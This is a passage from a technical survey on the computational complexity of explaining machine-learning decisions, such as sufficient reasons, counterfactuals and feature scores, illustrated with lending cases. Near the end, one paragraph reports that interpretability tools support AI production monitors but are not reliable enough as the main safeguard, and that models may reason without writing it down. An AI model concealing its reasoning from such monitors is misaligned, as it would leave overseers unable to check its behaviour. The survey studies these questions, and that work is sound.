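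The scores can also rank features in completely the wrong order. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model that returns 1 for everyone with feature A. Without A, it returns 3/2 for those with B and −1/2 for the rest. For someone with both, A alone determines the output, but A scores 0 and B scores 1/4. Fixing A raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if B is not yet fixed and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if B is already fixed, so the two effects cancel. The paper also gives similar examples with continuous models.

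Shapley values can be defended as correct measures of how the average output changes as facts about the person become known, and guarantors do help the average applicant. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each set of features. This defense does not help a creditor that has to state in its letter why it refused this particular applicant.

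Létoffé and colleagues therefore propose another value function, which assigns 1 to a set of features if it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the guarantor example, the missing income gets the whole score of 1.

Correcting the scores can make them harder to compute. For some circuits whose ordinary scores take polynomial time to compute, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would also decide relevance, so Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that no such score can take polynomial time to compute for these circuits unless P = NP. This argument does not apply to single decision trees, because relevance is easy to decide for them.

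Létoffé and colleagues estimate the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, their program tests sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so an insufficient set of features can pass if the sample contains no counterexample. Their program took 49 seconds on images of handwritten digits, while the SHAP package took 281. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' rankings, but the average overlap, where 1 means identical top features, ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a small data set about irises.

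### What no amount of computing can recover

An applicant who sees a positive score for her income may conclude that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference can be no better than a random guess, even when the scores are exact.

Their theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

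The idea behind the proof is simple when the model has a single feature, here income. The applicant's score must equal the model's output for her minus the average output. Suppose the output rises with income near her present income. Changing the model only at incomes far from hers can move the average, and therefore her score, to any level. The same is true if the output falls with income near hers. A person who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether a small increase in her income would raise or lower the output.

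The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and part of the comparison group must lie outside the range of changes she is interested in. The proof would also extend to features with more than a few distinct values. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to bend in this way. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

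The "no better than guessing" result describes the worst case over all such models, so it does not by itself show that scores fail on the networks lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the scores on eight data sets, one about credit approval, with ten trained networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the applicant sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

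They propose querying the model directly. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 percent change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1 percent. The test detects a real effect over 90 percent of the time and never reports a false one. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the inputs do. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together, but it is small for one feature at a time. A controller that wants to give the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested in CK's case should therefore vary the data and report how the output changes.

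### Questions that scores do answer

Scores are still suitable for dividing a difference among features. If a consumer asks why her risk estimate is twelve points worse than the average, Shapley values divide all twelve points among her features. The firm has to say which group of people the average covers. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) compares Shapley values with related scores by the properties each guarantees, so that a user can choose one for the task.

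Feature importance scores can also help to show that a model uses a forbidden feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that a feature that never changes the output has a score of zero. A non-zero interventional score for nationality therefore proves that nationality changes the output for at least some inputs. An auditor who estimates the score by sampling can prove this without an accurate estimate, by finding one run in which changing only the nationality changes the output. Conditional scores do not allow this conclusion, since a feature that the model ignores can score highly if it is correlated with one that the model uses. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature either. In the payslip example, employment scored zero although it determined which document the lender required.

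## What a hardness proof predicts about real systems

Suppose a lender that uses a neural network tells a regulator that it cannot give refused applicants their smallest sufficient reasons because computing them is intractable. It has been proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a smallest sufficient reason for every applicant and every network. But the lender has only one network and perhaps a few thousand applicants a month. Before accepting the defence, the regulator needs to know whether this network is one of the hard cases, how big it is, whether a slightly longer reason would do, and how safe it is to assume that P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

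### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Theorists build the hard cases in these proofs on purpose. The lender with 250 conditions came from a logic puzzle, and a network trained on loan records might never resemble it. Artelt and colleagues therefore call for more study of average cases. They also suggest settling for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of searching for the best one, since existing methods often miss the best answer but still return a useful one.

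However, the hardness extends beyond a few freak cases. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study small sufficient reasons for networks with a single hidden layer. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can get all but a small number of cases right. A "small number" here grows only like a fixed power of the input's length, while the total number of cases doubles with every extra bit of input. A lender could accept an algorithm that failed on one case in a million, and the theorem does not rule one out, because its errors would eventually exceed that limit.

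Theory therefore leaves open how often real models are hard to explain, and researchers have to measure it.

### What solvers manage on a laptop

Researchers can compute exact explanations by translating the model into logical or arithmetic constraints and giving these to a general-purpose solver. To find a subset-minimal sufficient reason, a program starts with all the applicant's features fixed and releases one. The solver then checks whether every application that agrees with hers on the remaining fixed features gets the same decision. If so, the feature stays released. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. The program repeats this for each feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. For tree ensembles and neural networks, however, each check is an instance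 of a coNP-complete problem.

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) timed such programs on a laptop for 3,755 predictions from 21 public data sets, with a limit of five minutes per explanation. They built the tree ensembles with XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many small trees, and used 50 trees per class. The ReLU networks had two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 units, and at most 1,121 adjustable numbers.

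| Model | Features | Guarantee | Mean time | Median time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | 7–60 | Subset-minimal sufficient reason | 1.53 s | 0.27 s | None |
| Tree ensemble | 7–60 | Subset-minimal set of changes that reverses the decision | 0.78 s | 0.18 s | None |
| Tree ensemble | 7–60 | The same, plus a list of facts that must stay as they are | 2.10 s | 0.50 s | None |
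| Tree ensemble | 7–60 | Every closest counterfactual | At least 51.9 s | 2.17 s | 11.4% |
| ReLU network | 7–60 | Subset-minimal sufficient reason | 0.24 s | 0.08 s | None |
| ReLU network | 7–60 | Subset-minimal set of changes that reverses the decision | 0.06 s | 0.03 s | None |
| ReLU network | 7–60 | The same, plus a list of facts that must stay as they are | 0.31 s | 0.08 s | None |

The logical encodings of the tree ensembles had up to 10,183 variables, far too many to try every combination of values, yet the solver never timed out when computing a sufficient reason. coNP-completeness was therefore not a practical obstacle for models of this size.

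The rows listing facts that must not change concern a stronger kind of counterfactual. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady income, or who has both collateral and a guarantor. An applicant with only collateral could learn that adding a guarantor will get her the loan if she keeps her collateral, whatever happens to her income. For tree ensembles, counterfactuals of this kind left an average of 58 percent of the features free to vary. For networks, the average was 17 percent, or 22 percent with an extra step that chose a more secure counterfactual.

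The only task that timed out was listing every closest counterfactual, which took more than five minutes in 428 cases. When the program finished, it found between 1 and 17,697 of them, with a median of 19. Finding one closest counterfactual is easier than listing them all, so the timeouts do not show that finding one is infeasible. The experiment also did not include finding the smallest sufficient reason, the Σ₂ᵖ-complete task in the lender's defence.

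The length of the explanations was a bigger problem than the time needed to compute them. The data sets had 27 features on average, and sufficient reasons averaged 19.7 features for networks and 9.0 for tree ensembles. A letter listing twenty facts that together guaranteed a refusal would be exact, but European law also requires the information to be concise.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and none of the data sets concerns lending. But small models can be good enough for tables of data. The networks and the tree ensembles each classified about 93 percent of unseen cases correctly, averaged over the 21 data sets. A lender whose application form has a few dozen entries may therefore not need a network too big for a solver to handle.

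Image networks are harder to explain. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient reason for a network only within a set radius of the input, so the guarantee covers only limited changes to the other pixels. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses this kind of guarantee on standard image-recognition tests and allows the verifier up to 60 seconds per query. Its results for the larger of two networks are averages over three images.

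### Which quantity has to grow

Two exponential algorithms can differ enormously in speed. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method for 3-SAT that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time grows with the length of the formula multiplied by φⁿ, where *n* is the number of variables and φ, the golden ratio, is about 1.618. With sixty variables, φⁿ is about 3.5 × 10¹². At a million steps a second, ignoring the factor for the formula's length, the method would take forty days, while trying every combination would take 36,500 years. A polynomial algorithm can also be too slow to use. One that takes *n*¹⁰ steps would need about 19,000 years for sixty variables at the same speed.

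Parameterised complexity studies which parts of the input make the running time grow. Suppose a lender approves everyone except applicants to whom some refusal rule applies, and each rule lists at most three yes/no features. A refused applicant with sixty features wants to know whether changing at most ten would get her approved. Testing every set of up to ten changes takes about 93 billion runs of the lender's model. A faster program picks any rule that applies to her. She has to change at least one of the features it lists, so the program tries each in turn, then repeats the process with any rule that still applies. With a limit of ten changes, it tries at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, however many features the form has.

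The better program shows that the problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* when both the number of changes and the length of the rules stay small. This means the running time is at most *f*(*k*) × *nᶜ*, where *k* is the small quantity, *n* is the size of the input and *c* is a constant. The function *f* may grow very fast but does not depend on *n*. The first program only places the problem in the class *XP*, where *k* may appear in the exponent of *n*. Problems that are *W[1]-hard* probably have no fixed-parameter algorithm. A standard example is finding *k* people who all know each other in a group of *n*. *W[2]-hard* problems are thought to be harder still.

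*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) classifies explanation problems for decision trees, rule sets and ensembles in this way, assuming yes/no features. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Explanation | What stays small | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that runs in polynomial time | Fewest changes | Number of changes | In XP |
| Single decision tree | Smallest sufficient reason | Size of the reason | In XP, but W[1]-hard |
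| Tree ensemble | Smallest reason or fewest changes | Number of trees and size of each | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Tree ensemble | Subset-minimal sufficient reason | Size of each tree only | coNP-hard |
| Set of rules | Subset-minimal sufficient reason | Length of each rule only | coNP-hard |
| Set of rules | Smallest reason or fewest changes | Number of rules | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Set of rules | Fewest changes | Number of changes only | W[2]-hard |

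If only the number of trees in an ensemble stays small, finding a subset-minimal reason is in XP, so the exponent in the running time can grow with each extra tree. Bassan and colleagues prove that even checking a proposed reason is hard for a counterpart of W[1] in this case.

A model can be hard to explain exactly even if it is just a list of short rules, which some people may consider the most transparent kind of model. Each condition of the puzzle lender can become a refusal rule with three facts, such as "refuse if *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0", so a set of short rules can encode the same puzzle. A regulator who wants rules that a lender can explain exactly should therefore limit both the number of rules and the length of each one.

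A counterfactual often needs to change only a few features. In the experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, the median number was one for both tree ensembles and networks. A lender can test every change to a single answer on a form with sixty yes/no questions by running its model sixty times. Amounts such as income need more runs because they have many possible values.

### Approximate answers and invalid ones

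DiCE, a widely used heuristic for counterfactuals, performed much better in measurements than Artelt and colleagues' theorems on approximate counterfactuals would seem to suggest. It changed 2.31 features on average for the tree ensembles, compared with 1.97 for the solver, and 2.08 for the networks, compared with 2.06. These results don't contradict the theorems, which concern the worst case, yes/no features and a different measure of success. The solver's answers are also only subset-minimal, and DiCE found a shorter one in about 13 percent of the tree cases and 20 percent of the network cases.

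The experiments also show how often heuristics go wrong. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the model on every proposed counterfactual to check whether the decision changed. They then computed a subset-minimal sufficient reason for the *new* decision. If that reason leaves out a feature the heuristic had changed, the person can undo that change and keep the new decision, so the change was unnecessary. The true share of advice with unnecessary changes may be higher than the table shows, because another sufficient reason might have left out other features.

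| Heuristic | Model | No valid counterfactual | Valid, with an unnecessary change | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | Tree ensemble | 1 of 3,755 | 22.6% | 0.48 s |
| DiCE | ReLU network | None | 9.2% | 0.41 s |
| Growing Spheres | Tree ensemble | None | 0.7% | 5.5 s |
| Growing Spheres | ReLU network | 1.7% | 6.1% | 27.6 s |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | Tree ensemble | 7.8% | 99.2% | 41.1 s |
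| Wachter and colleagues' method | ReLU network | 10.6% | 82.6% | 4.2 s |

The heuristics were often slower than the exact solver, which took 2.1 seconds on average for the trees and 0.3 for the networks. This was partly because the program for Wachter and colleagues' method aimed for a predicted probability of 1, which encourages extra changes, and tried several settings for every case. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking. Advice with no unnecessary change can also still be poor, as with Growing Spheres, which changed 9.8 features on average for networks, while the solver changed 1.9.

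Running the model once is enough to detect an invalid counterfactual, but an invalid sufficient reason is harder to detect. Anchors, a heuristic that Ribeiro and others published in 2018, searches for sufficient reasons by making small changes to the applicant's data and checking whether the decision stays the same. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, its results only approximate sufficient reasons.

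Testing a proposed reason on a random sample can miss many exceptions. Suppose the reason fixes ten of sixty yes/no features, and one in 10,000 of the applications that share those ten values gets a different decision. A random sample of 1,000 such applications will contain no exception about 90 percent of the time, so the reason will usually pass, even though more than 100 billion possible applications contradict it. The lender would be wrong to write that these ten facts guaranteed the refusal, but could correctly write that they nearly always lead to refusal among applications drawn in the same way as the sample.

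### The hypothesis refuted in October 2026

Many lower bounds in computer science rested on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. ETH was the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, meaning that for some constant *b* greater than 1, every algorithm takes at least *b*ⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* variables. AI models at two companies independently refuted it. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input. A computer has checked both proofs in the proof language Lean.

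Cook quotes a simplified version of OpenAI's result by Shiva Kintali. For every positive number ε, however small, some algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables and *m* conditions in at most

*C* × (*n* + *m* + 1)*ᶜ* × 2^(ε*n*)

steps, where the constants *C* and *c* depend on ε. The exponential part can therefore grow as slowly as one likes, at the price of constants that may be gigantic. This is still not polynomial time, and whether P equals NP remains open.

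The earlier hardness results for each type of model still hold, as do Artelt and colleagues' results on approximation, because both rely on P ≠ NP and not on ETH.

Explicit exponential lower bounds are no longer justified. ETH would have supported the claim that deciding whether the puzzle lender's refused applicants have any counterfactual takes at least *b*ⁿ steps for *n* features. That claim is now false, because the question is 3-SAT in another form and the new algorithms solve it faster. A lender can still tell a regulator that no polynomial-time method works for all networks unless P = NP, but it should not say that explaining its own network "must take exponential time".

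The parameterised results are only partly affected. Ordyniak and colleagues' algorithms still work, and their reductions are still correct. But a W[1]-hardness result is evidence against a fast algorithm only if W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. One of the main arguments for this was that a fixed-parameter algorithm for any of them would refute ETH. Now that ETH is false, that argument fails. The refutation does not supply such an algorithm, though, and the remaining evidence against one is mostly that theorists have searched for decades without success. More specific bounds, such as the claim that finding *k* mutual acquaintances among *n* people takes time *n* to a power proportional to *k*, also relied on ETH.

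In practice nothing has changed. Stefan Szeider, one of Ordyniak's co-authors, calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every combination. The version with the best bound needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (a clause is one condition of the puzzle), a number with 39,457 digits. On every puzzle that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm just tries every combination, so for sixty variables it is far slower than the method from 1985.

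Theorists had used ETH as a working assumption for years, so its refutation is a reason for some humility about P ≠ NP as well. But P ≠ NP is a weaker and safer claim, since ETH implies it and it can be true even if ETH is false.

### Circuits inside a language model

The explanations discussed so far concern a model's inputs. Researchers also try to explain large language models from the inside by looking for *circuits*, small groups of a network's units that carry out a particular task. If a lender used a language model to read applications, such a circuit might show what the model did with an applicant's employment history.

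Adolfi and colleagues study how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the family that includes the ReLU networks discussed earlier. A *sufficient circuit* is a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are switched off. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must work for all inputs. The problem remains hard in the parameterised sense for shallow networks. Finding the smallest circuit is also hard to approximate under every notion of approximation the paper considers.

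Some weaker problems can be solved efficiently. One is to find a sufficient circuit and a single unit whose removal breaks it. Starting with the whole network, which gives the right output, a program can switch off units one after another, in any order, until the output changes. The units still on just before the change form the circuit, and the next unit switched off is the one that breaks it. By repeatedly halving the range in which the change must lie, the program can find such a point among a million units in about twenty runs. The circuit may still contain many useless units. Another easy problem is to find units that respond strongly to every text in one set and weakly to every text in another, because a program can check each unit separately.

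Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain the mixed record of existing tools. A method by Conmy and others removes components one at a time, whenever doing so barely changes the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding circuits with one component whose removal is known to break them. This would explain why such tools often return circuits that have unnecessary parts, or that match the network on the test examples but not on others.

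The theorems apply only partly to language models. Transformers, the networks behind these models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results bear on the search for circuits at the level of single units. Training might produce structure that makes this search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues thought in 2025 that the evidence pointed the other way. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more hopeful, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, circuits in real models may be easier to find than the theorems suggest, but understanding individual units is different from finding a smallest circuit and proving that it is sufficient.

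Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have scaled back their ambitions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about eighteen months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the worry that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team posted in December 2025, describes a similar shift. Neither shift is evidence for the complexity theorems, since complete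 explanations could be difficult for many other reasons.

Current solvers do not overcome this difficulty. The largest network in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments had about a thousand parameters, and the largest language models have roughly a billion times as many. A lender that used such a model could not prove that a set of facts guaranteed a refusal. It could still test single changes to an application, repeating each test if the model's answers varied between runs.

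## Guarantees that can be computed efficiently

A lender that cannot compute the smallest sufficient reason can still offer other guarantees. It can settle for a sufficient reason with no superfluous facts, accept a small chance of error, describe the model as a whole, or switch to a model that is easier to explain. Each option has drawbacks, some of which are easy to overlook.

### Dropping facts one at a time

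The solver programs timed on a laptop found subset-minimal sufficient reasons with the *deletion algorithm*. It frees an applicant's facts one at a time and fixes a fact again only if the decision could otherwise change. For example, the lender approves anyone who has either a steady income and no past default, or collateral, a guarantor and savings. An applicant who meets all five conditions asks why she was approved.

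| Fact released | Facts still fixed | Approval still certain? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | Clean record, collateral, guarantor, savings | Yes | Drop |
| Clean record | Collateral, guarantor, savings | Yes | Drop |
| Collateral | Guarantor, savings | No | Keep |
| Guarantor | Collateral, savings | No | Keep |
| Savings | Collateral, guarantor | No | Keep |

The answer is collateral, guarantor and savings, after five checks. Testing every subset would take 32. With sixty features, the algorithm needs sixty checks.

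The algorithm needs only one pass because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when facts are added to it. If removing collateral makes the approval uncertain while many other facts are fixed, removing it also makes the approval uncertain when fewer of those facts are fixed, so the algorithm never has to recheck a fact it has kept. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), this property is central to the algorithms for many kinds of model.

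The algorithm may not return the shortest reason. The smallest reason here has two facts, and the algorithm would have found it if it had released collateral, guarantor or savings first. The difference in length can be much larger. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that one decision can have a reason with a single fact and another subset-minimal reason with all the remaining facts. For example, a lender might approve anyone who has either a guarantor or all of 59 other documents.

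The lender can also partly control what it discloses by choosing the order in which it tries to release facts. The first fact it tries stays in the reason only if every sufficient reason contains it. A lender that would rather not mention an applicant's address can therefore try the address first. If it can be released, the letter will omit it and still be accurate, even if another, equally valid reason includes it.

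The cost of each check depends on the model.

| Model | How to check whether the decision is still certain | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Give each released feature the value that most threatens the decision, and add up the points | One sum |
| Decision tree | Follow every branch that the fixed facts allow | Proportional to the size of the tree |
| Monotonic model of any kind | Run the model with the released features at their lowest values, then at their highest | Two runs |
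| Tree ensemble or neural network | Use a solver | coNP-complete |

A readable model is not always efficient to check. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) counts naive Bayes models, which combine a separate probability for each feature, among those with a polynomial-time check. It instead groups decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules, with forests and neural networks.

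*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) presents the method for monotonic models. It needs no access to the model's interior and handles numerical inputs as well as yes/no ones. In the paper's example, a model computes a student's score from a quiz (30 percent), an exam (60 percent) and homework (10 percent), but uses the mark for an optional project instead if that is higher. A student with 10, 10 and 5 and no project gets an A. The explanation includes the quiz and exam marks, because the grade could drop to C if the quiz mark fell to 0, and to E if the exam mark did. It leaves out the homework and project marks, because 10 in both the quiz and the exam already gives a score of 9, which is enough for an A. Finding this explanation takes eight runs of the model.

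With a single decision tree, a lender can also list every subset-minimal set of changes that would reverse a decision. For each path to the opposite decision, it lists the features where the applicant's answers differ from that path. It then discards any list that contains all of another. Marques-Silva notes that this takes polynomial time, since there are no more lists than endpoints in the tree. An employer that used a tree could therefore use the same method to check whether a different race alone, or a different race and sex together, would have got Kenji the job.

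For any other model, a lender can limit the guarantee to past applicants, promising only that none who shared the stated facts got a different decision. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that finding such a subset-minimal reason takes time proportional to *m* × *n*², for *m* stored cases and *n* features. With 10,000 cases and sixty features, that is 36 million steps. But this promise can mean almost nothing. If the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, a set of fourteen facts will more often than not match none of the 10,000 cases, so no case can contradict it.

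All of this assumes that the complete application settles the decision, which is true for a form with fixed questions but can be false for text. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of a review that consists of the word "great". The word does not guarantee a positive rating, because "not great" also contains it. They found such cases in nine of the ten data sets of molecules, proteins, peptides and texts they examined. A lender that fed applicants' letters to a language model could not always give a sufficient reason made up of passages from the letter, however much computing it used.

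### Accepting a small chance of error

A reason that holds for 99 percent of applications is often shorter than one that holds for all of them, but in general it is harder to compute, because checking a candidate means counting exceptions instead of looking for one. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), an early version of the paper on binary classifiers by Wäldchen and colleagues, proves that finding a small probabilistic reason for a logical circuit is complete for NP^PP. Problems in this class combine a search with a question about counts, and the class contains every level of the polynomial hierarchy.

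Random sampling makes the check easy if the lender tolerates a margin, such as accepting sets above 95 percent, rejecting those below 90 and allowing either answer in between. The search remains hard even with this margin. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any positive number. Since α can be tiny, this rules out nearly every guarantee better than that of listing every feature in the application.

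For decision trees, the counting is easy, at least if the features are independent, but the deletion algorithm still fails. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that can be adapted to lending. A model approves applicants who have at most one of three debts: a card balance, a car loan and an overdraft. Because of a quirk in its training data, it also approves those who have all three. An applicant with all three debts asks for a reason that holds with probability at least 5/8.

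- With all three debts fixed, approval is certain.
- With any two fixed, the probability is 1/2, because approval depends on the third.
- With nothing fixed, it is 5/8, because the model approves five of the eight combinations.

The algorithm starts with three facts and stops because it cannot remove any single one. But the empty set also meets the threshold, so the three-fact reason is not subset-minimal. Checking facts one at a time is not enough when adding a fact can lower the probability. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find subset-minimal probabilistic reasons for all decision trees and thresholds unless P = NP. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the size of the smallest such reason for a tree is hard.

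A lender that refuses nine out of ten applicants could meet a 90 percent threshold with a letter that gives no reasons, because a randomly drawn applicant already has a 90 percent chance of refusal. A threshold is informative only if it is well above the share of all applicants who get the same decision.

The hardness can be avoided for some kinds of tree. In a monotonic tree, each fact in an approved applicant's favour can only raise the probability of approval, so a program can drop the unfavourable facts first and run the deletion algorithm on the rest. Arenas and colleagues also give polynomial-time methods that find even the smallest reason in trees where each branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree.

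Another option is to guarantee only that removing any *single* fact would push the probability below the threshold. The deletion algorithm achieves this if it rechecks the remaining facts until it cannot remove any of them. A single pass is not enough, because a fact it kept at first may become removable after it has removed others. In the debt example, it would return all three facts. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that, in tests on large decision trees, such reasons were quick to compute and noticeably shorter than the applicant's path through the tree. For neural networks, shorter reasons can take much longer to compute. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) tested networks with two-valued weights on distinguishing handwritten digits. For zeros and eights, allowing a 1 percent chance of error cut the average reason from 28.8 features to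 10.1, but raised the average time from half a second to almost six minutes.

Blanc and colleagues obtain an efficient method for any model with yes/no features by weakening the guarantee in two more ways. The method may fail for a small share η of applications, and its limit on the length of a reason depends on the average for the model instead of the minimum for the applicant. For the remaining applications, it finds a set of features that settles the decision with probability at least 1 − ε. The size of this set is at most a polynomial in *C*, 1/ε and 1/η, where *C* is the average size of the smallest certain reason over all possible applications. This bound holds regardless of how many features the form has. The running time is also polynomial.

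The method relies on *noise sensitivity*, which is how often the decision changes when each feature of an application has a small chance of being redrawn at random. At each step, it finds the feature that would reduce noise sensitivity most on average if fixed, and fixes it at the applicant's value. After the last step, it samples applications that share the fixed values and reports failure if too many of them get a different decision from the applicant's.

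Anchors, by contrast, adds whichever feature gives the largest immediate increase in the probability. Suppose a model approves an application when the employment status on the form matches the one in the tax register. Neither entry raises the probability alone, so Anchors doesn't rank them above 58 irrelevant features and may add all of those first. But fixing either entry reduces the noise sensitivity, so the method of Blanc and colleagues finds the pair.

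The conditions are restrictive, because "most applications" means most of the forms that coin flips would produce, and real applicants' forms may be among the exceptions. The proven limit on length is also too large to be useful for a form with sixty questions. For *C* = 2, a 10 percent chance of error and a 10 percent share of failures, the exponents in the proof give more than 10⁵⁸ features, ignoring constant factors. The theorem does show how length scales as forms grow, and a lender could still run the method and rely on the sampling test at the end.

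### Explaining the model instead of the decision

The difficulty with probabilities largely disappears if the lender explains its model as a whole. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues score a set of features by the average rate at which applicants who match on those features get the same decision. Matching on one more feature can lower the rate for an individual applicant, but it never lowers the average.

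The reason is a short piece of algebra. In a group of applicants of whom a share *g* gets approved, two randomly drawn members get the same decision with probability *g*² + (1 − *g*)². Now divide the group by a further feature into parts of relative size *P* and 1 − *P*, with approval rates *g*₁ and *g*₀. The average agreement within the parts exceeds the agreement in the whole group by

2*P*(1 − *P*)(*g*₁ − *g*₀)²,

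which cannot be negative. In the debt example, fixing the card balance lowers the probability of approval from 5/8 to 1/2 for the applicant with three debts. For all applicants together, the average agreement rises from 17/32 to 18/32.

This *monotonicity* makes the deletion algorithm work again. The algorithm finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any model if the lender averages over a fixed set of stored applications. There may be very many such reasons. For a model that takes a majority vote of 21 yes/no features, 352,716 sets of eleven features are equally good at a suitable threshold.

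Approximating the *smallest* global explanation requires more than monotonicity. A function is *submodular* if a feature adds less to its value the more features are already in the set. Bassan and colleagues show that submodularity holds, for independent features, when the explanation is a set of features whose redrawing changes the decision with a given average probability. A greedy algorithm can then start with the empty set and repeatedly add the feature that helps most. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of stored cases. Bassan and colleagues call this factor constant because they treat the data set as fixed.

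Global sufficient reasons have the opposite property, *supermodularity*, which means that features can contribute more together than separately, as the two employment entries do. A greedy program can therefore choose poorly, so the approximation factor includes a further term that depends on how much a feature's contribution changes as others are added. Both approximation results assume that features are independent, which is rarely true of real applicants.

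The corresponding problems for a single decision remain NP-hard. For neural networks and tree ensembles, Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the smallest local reason within any bounded factor, even with one stored case. The fast method for past applicants seems to avoid this hardness because it compares the applicant only with complete past applications. With one stored case, the problem is hard only if the program combines the applicant's fixed facts with the stored person's other answers, which creates applications nobody submitted.

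A global explanation can also be wrong about the person who asks. For the five-feature lender, income and default record account for the decisions with an average agreement of 0.84. Suppose an applicant without a steady income got her loan through collateral, a guarantor and savings. Only one in eight of the possible applicants with the same income and default record is approved, so those two features would suggest that she was refused. A supervisor can learn from the global explanation what the model mostly relies on, but someone contesting a decision needs to know what happened in her own case, and the GDPR entitles her to an account of the procedure actually applied to her data.

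### Changing the model

The most reliable way to make explanations efficient to compute is to choose a model that allows it. A linear model gives smallest reasons and closest counterfactuals quickly. A tree quickly gives subset-minimal reasons and a complete list of changes, although its smallest reasons are still hard to find. A monotonic model needs only two runs per check, however complex it is internally. But it must be monotonic in every feature, which can misrepresent real relationships, for instance if both very few and very many credit cards are associated with missed payments.

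A lender that wants to keep a neural network can train it to produce reasons along with its decisions. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, give the network a second output, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features whose numbers are above a threshold form the proposed reason. During training, the network processes each example twice, and in the second pass the proposed features keep their values while the others change. Training penalises the network if its prediction changes, and for every feature it includes in the reason.

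The other features can take a fixed filler value, random values, or the most damaging values an attack can find within a small range. The results below use attacks for the images and fixed filler for the texts.

| Task | Change in accuracy | Share of the input in the reason | Reasons that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | +0.15% | 1.4% | 99.3% |
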